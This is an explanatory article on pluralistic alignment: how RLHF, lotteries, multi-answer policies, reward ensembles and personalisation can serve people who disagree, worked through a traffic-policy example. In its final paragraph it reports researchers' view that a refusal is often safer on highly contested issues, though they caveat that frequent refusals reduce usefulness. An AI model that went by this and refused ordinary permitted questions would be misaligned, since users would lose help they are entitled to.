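Here H is the entropy and R is the average reward under RLHF. The solution is proportional to e^(λr), where λ is just large enough to meet the constraint. In tests on four small open models, with GPT-4o judging answer quality, QEMPO gave more varied answers than RLHF every time, as did a version with a KL constraint.

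QEMPO removes the influence of a lopsided reference policy, but it can't correct the reward. With a uniform reference policy, it gives the same traffic mixture as RLHF. In the earlier example, where the reference policy gives no change 80% of the time, RLHF at τ = 1 has an average reward of about −0.16. An even split has an average reward of zero, so it meets the constraint, and QEMPO chooses it because no policy has higher entropy. The worst-case win rate rises from 35% to 45%, but people's preferences didn't determine the even split.

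Developers can also reward variety directly. Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave a model extra reward for a path that used different concepts from its other attempts, and it explored considerably more concepts than with ordinary GRPO. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar methods for text, including DivPO, which favours responses that are good and rare, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise. Rewards for rarity don't distinguish a response that is rare because it expresses a neglected opinion from one that is rare because almost nobody agrees with it.

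None of these experiments tests whether a model gives each answer as often as a maximal lottery or a proportional rule would, given people's preferences. The data from Jiang and colleagues come closest to allowing such a test, because 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of responses per request. But ten pairs are only enough to compare five responses with one another, and 25 labels per pair are far fewer than the roughly 400 needed to detect a 55% majority like the one that completes the traffic cycle.

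## Is drawing one answer at random an acceptable way to serve a divided public?

Drawing an answer at random is easiest to defend for opinion questions that many people ask, where no likely answer does serious harm. It is hard to defend when the question has a true answer or when a bad answer would do serious harm. A developer who can show users several answers, or let them choose a point of view, often doesn't need to pick one at random.

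### The case for drawing lots

Suppose one person prefers response y to z and another prefers z to y. A rule that always picks the same response must favour one of the people or one of the responses. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, concludes that impartial choice seems to require lotteries. He adds that the ancient Athenians chose officials by lot and widely regarded this as a principal characteristic of democracy.

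This argument requires a lottery only in symmetric cases, such as an exact tie or a cycle among three equal groups. The groups in the traffic example differ in size, so a rule can always pick the charge (y1) while treating all people and all responses by the same standard. A broader argument is that everyone should have some chance of getting the answer they want. But this argument favours proportional lotteries, since a maximal lottery gives 49% of people no chance if the other 51% agree on a favourite.

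Majority cycles provide a better argument for maximal lotteries. In a cycle, whichever response the developer picks, a majority prefers another, so the developer has to decide which majority to ignore. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) confirms that a rule without randomness also has to give up one of the two consistency axioms that maximal lotteries satisfy.

Repetition makes lotteries more acceptable. Aziz (2020), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, describes three fair ways to treat two people who want opposite outcomes. They can toss a coin, split the time equally between the outcomes, or alternate if the decision recurs. The three are mathematically equivalent, but Aziz accepts that many people dislike making important decisions by coin toss. He therefore thinks the approach may be especially useful for sharing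 time and budgets.

A chatbot draws an answer each time it is asked, so its answers are more like a recurring decision than a single draw. If 10,000 people ask the traffic question, a model that uses the maximal lottery will recommend the charge to about 5,000 of them, cheaper buses (y2) to about 1,000 and no change (y3) to about 4,000. No single answer applies to everyone, so there is no one result for a majority to oppose. But each user sees only one answer and may not know that others got different ones.

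### What a win rate of one half means

A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any rival, but this is an average over users and draws. The next table shows the lottery's win rate for each group in the traffic example if the rival always recommends no change. Identical answers count as half a win.

| Group | Lottery's win rate against "no change" |
|---|---|
| 45% who like the charge best | 80% |
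| 30% who like cheaper buses best | 30% |
| 25% who like no change best | 20% |
| Everyone | 50% |

No group has a win rate of 50%. If each person voted for the policy more likely to give them the better answer, the rival would win by 55% to 45%. The lottery ties on overall win rate only because its win rate among supporters of the charge is so high.

Brandt points out that when there is no Condorcet winner, a majority would vote to replace any lottery, even a maximal one. Each response in the lottery is beaten by some other response, and a majority prefers the lottery that moves the first response's probability to the second. In the traffic example, moving the charge's 50% to no change produces a policy of 10% cheaper buses and 90% no change. The 55% who prefer no change to the charge are all better off, however strong or weak their feelings. Excluding lotteries isn't a remedy, though. In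 *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (1969), Zeckhauser argued that majority voting can lead to unattractive choices when lotteries are not among the options.

If the model draws separately for each of many users, the draws average out and about half of the users will prefer their answer to the rival's. If the developer draws once and gives everyone the same answer, the share who prefer it to that of a rival that always recommends no change will be 45%, 75% or 50%, depending on the draw.

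### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a user may get the answer they like least. In the traffic example, the maximal lottery gives people their last choice 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 30% if the system always recommends the charge. Defenders can reply that always recommending the charge disappoints the same 30% of people every time, whereas the lottery varies who is disappointed. This reply is stronger if people ask many such questions than if they ask one.

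Drawing an answer at random can lower average satisfaction. Brandt considers three people, two of whom prefer a to b. A proportional lottery, which picks a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3, satisfies the average person with probability 5/9, compared with 2/3 for always choosing a. The gap widens if people dislike risk. But the lottery gives the third person a 1/3 chance of getting b, which Brandt describes as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

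Inconsistent answers are another problem. Two people who ask the traffic question separately will get different recommendations 58% of the time, and so will one person who asks twice. A developer could fix this for individuals by tying the draw to the user's account. The average win rate wouldn't change as long as the draw was independent of the user's views. But a user who disliked the answer would keep getting it, and two colleagues could still receive conflicting advice.

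Choosing at random is also inappropriate when people disagree about a fact. If two-thirds of labellers prefer the correct answer to a medical question, a proportional lottery gives the wrong one a third of the time. A maximal lottery always gives the correct answer in this case, but it would sometimes give a false one if the labellers' preferences formed a cycle. Unlike randomising, better evidence or more expert labellers would help identify the correct answer.

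Brandt thinks that electing a political leader by lottery would probably be controversial, while choosing a restaurant or background music at random seems natural. He also cites strong evidence that most real political elections have a Condorcet winner, in which case a maximal lottery doesn't randomise. This weakens the objections to chance, but it also means that maximal lotteries would provide less variety than their supporters might hope. However, questions put to chatbots may not resemble elections.

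Finally, lotteries can be hard to explain. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues argue that people often use voting in automated decisions because it is easy to explain, and that intricate randomised rules can lose this advantage. If a user asked why the model recommends cheaper buses only 10% of the time, the explanation would be that the other two responses are nearly tied with each other. Random dictatorship is much easier to explain because the model gives the favourite answer of a randomly chosen person.

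### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people with different values, and only one of them requires drawing answers at random.

**Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined into one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. For the traffic question, the model would explain the charge, cheaper buses and no change together. Nobody misses their preferred view by chance, but the user still has to choose, and someone must decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that deciding this badly can create false balance, where a weak position appears as credible as a strong one.

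Ordinary training may already encourage models to present several perspectives to some extent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the argument that long conversational answers typically include a few. Developers can also train for this directly. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, collected views from models of different communities and used another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses RLHF to teach one small model to present several perspectives itself.

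**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is a proportional lottery, so it has the strengths and weaknesses described above. It generally differs from a maximal lottery. The developer has to choose the population, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any claim of pluralism should specify whether it refers to people in general, a country or region, or a smaller group. The right proportions for the traffic question could be quite different for the city's residents and for the chatbot's users worldwide.

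**Steerable pluralism** means adopting a particular perspective on request. A user could ask for the best case for cheaper buses, or a company could set the model to follow its own policies. It is hard to check that the model has adopted the perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studied decisions in organisations, found that in one domain models could make similarly accurate decisions even though some matched the organisation's decision process much better than others. Such models might decide new cases differently, so testing only their decisions isn't enough.

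### Letting the user choose from several answers

If a question has more reasonable answers than a user wants to read, the model has to select a few. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that gives k responses and lets the user pick one. The model wins if the user likes any of these responses at least as much as a rival's single response, so an identical response counts as a full win, not half.

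A policy is (k, f(k))-robustly aligned if, for every prompt, it wins with probability at least f(k) against every rival that gives one response. Asymptotic universal alignment means that f(k) approaches one as k grows. Cai and Zheng prove that the best rate anyone can guarantee in general is

f(k) = k / (k + 1)

This is 67% for two responses, 75% for three and 90% for nine. The model can achieve it by drawing k responses independently from one suitable policy.

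The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player chooses a policy and draws one response from it. A player wins if a random user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others, and each player's payoff is their probability of winning. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. By symmetry, each player then wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No player can do better by switching policies, so any rival facing k draws from the shared policy also wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

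No policy can guarantee more, because preferences may be completely divided. Suppose there are a huge number of responses and people rank them in every possible order equally often. Any set of k responses leaves out nearly all of them, and 1/(k + 1) of people prefer any given omitted response to all k in the set.

NLHF doesn't achieve this rate. If 51% of people prefer the first of two responses, a model trained to the unpenalised equilibrium always gives the first, so ten draws are identical and the win rate against the second response stays at 51%. Cai and Zheng's equilibrium for two draws gives the first response 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%, and at least one of the draws satisfies the user in more than 87% of comparisons with either response.

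The best mixture therefore depends on how many answers the user will see. With a 90–10 split, the equilibrium gives the less popular response 25% of the time for two draws and 45% for ten. Those proportions make sense only when the user sees several answers. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the optimal guarantee for k responses still wins at least 1/(k + 1) of the time if the developer shows only one. This lower bound is only 10% for a policy designed for nine responses.

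In the traffic example, two draws from the maximal lottery win at least 68.5% of the time. The equilibrium for two draws is about 41% charge, 31% cheaper buses and 28% no change, which raises that minimum to 82%, but its two draws are identical about a third of the time. A model that always showed two different answers, choosing the pair at random with the right probabilities, could guarantee 89.5%. Showing all three would satisfy everyone without randomness. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because developers normally train models to give one response at a time, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of responses shown.

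The paper does not test the method on language models. It also acknowledges that users may not want to read many answers, and that software that chooses an answer for them may make mistakes.

### Several rewards instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small collection of rewards, each with a weight. The collection, or ensemble, is pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the rewards that rank y above z matches the share of people who prefer y to z. If reward r_j has weight α_j, the ensemble predicts

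p̂(y ≻ z) = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(y) > r_j(z)]

where 1[·] is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂(y ≻ z) − P(y ≻ z))² is at most ε, over prompts and pairs of responses from the original model.

Unlike a single reward, an ensemble can represent a cycle. In the traffic example, three rewards weighted 45%, 30% and 25%, one for each group's ranking, reproduce all three majorities exactly. Developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, but they need several labels for each comparison.

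A small ensemble can be enough, however large the population is. If we pick k people at random and give each person's reward a weight of 1/k, the expected squared error for a pair with true share P is P(1 − P)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So 25 rewards can achieve an ε of 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general (unless P = NP), even for a single prompt with known shares. They therefore add rewards one at a time, training each on the remaining error.

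They tested this on four datasets with up to eight rewards, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Ensembles of two to four rewards had a lower error than any single ranking could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six rewards. This improves on a single ranking, but not necessarily on the probabilities that an ordinary reward model predicts. In the traffic example, the Bradley–Terry predictions have a mean squared error of about 0.03, while the test's lower limit for a single ranking is 0.12. The advantage of an ensemble is that developers can train a separate policy on each reward. The researchers didn't train these policies, but they found that the rewards ranked sampled responses differently.

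They also prove that removing rewards far from mainstream opinion does limited damage to calibration, but this offers little reassurance on divisive questions. In MultiPref, one of their datasets, the average majority was 63%, so even the best reward must disagree with a random person about 37% of the time. The theorem defines an outlier as a reward whose disagreement rate exceeds some multiple of the best possible rate, plus a margin. At a multiple of three, that threshold exceeds 100%, so no reward can be an outlier. At multiples low enough for outliers to exist, the theorem still permits them to hold more than half of the total weight.

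A developer can use the resulting policies in any of the three ways that Sorensen and colleagues describe: show answers from all of them, let the user select one, or draw one at random according to the weights. In the traffic example, fully optimising the policies and drawing one at random would amount to random dictatorship. But calibration on pairs doesn't always determine people's first choices, as the earlier example of two populations with identical comparisons showed. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking people to rank more responses at once.

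### Personalisation

Personalisation fits the model to each user, so everyone in the traffic example could receive their favourite answer, which no single policy giving one answer can achieve. But the developer has to find out what each user wants, and group membership is a poor guide. Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that one person's preferences vary with the context. They also cite evidence that telling a model to adopt a persona, which takes less work, often gives inconsistent or stereotyped results.

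Accurate personalisation may reinforce people's biases and make the public more polarised if the model recommends the charge only to those who already support it. Halpern and colleagues give this as one reason to keep the ensemble small. That limits how closely the model can tailor its answers, though users could still choose the policy in the ensemble that agrees with them every time. A random draw would sometimes give them an opposing view, but a list of reasonable answers would do so reliably and make clear that other people disagree. This matters for the traffic question because the city can adopt only one traffic policy, however many recommendations its residents receive.

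Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues, so they don't recommend reflecting the population's views in those cases. They also warn that frequent refusals make a model less useful, and that an apparently neutral answer can be biased in how it frames the question.
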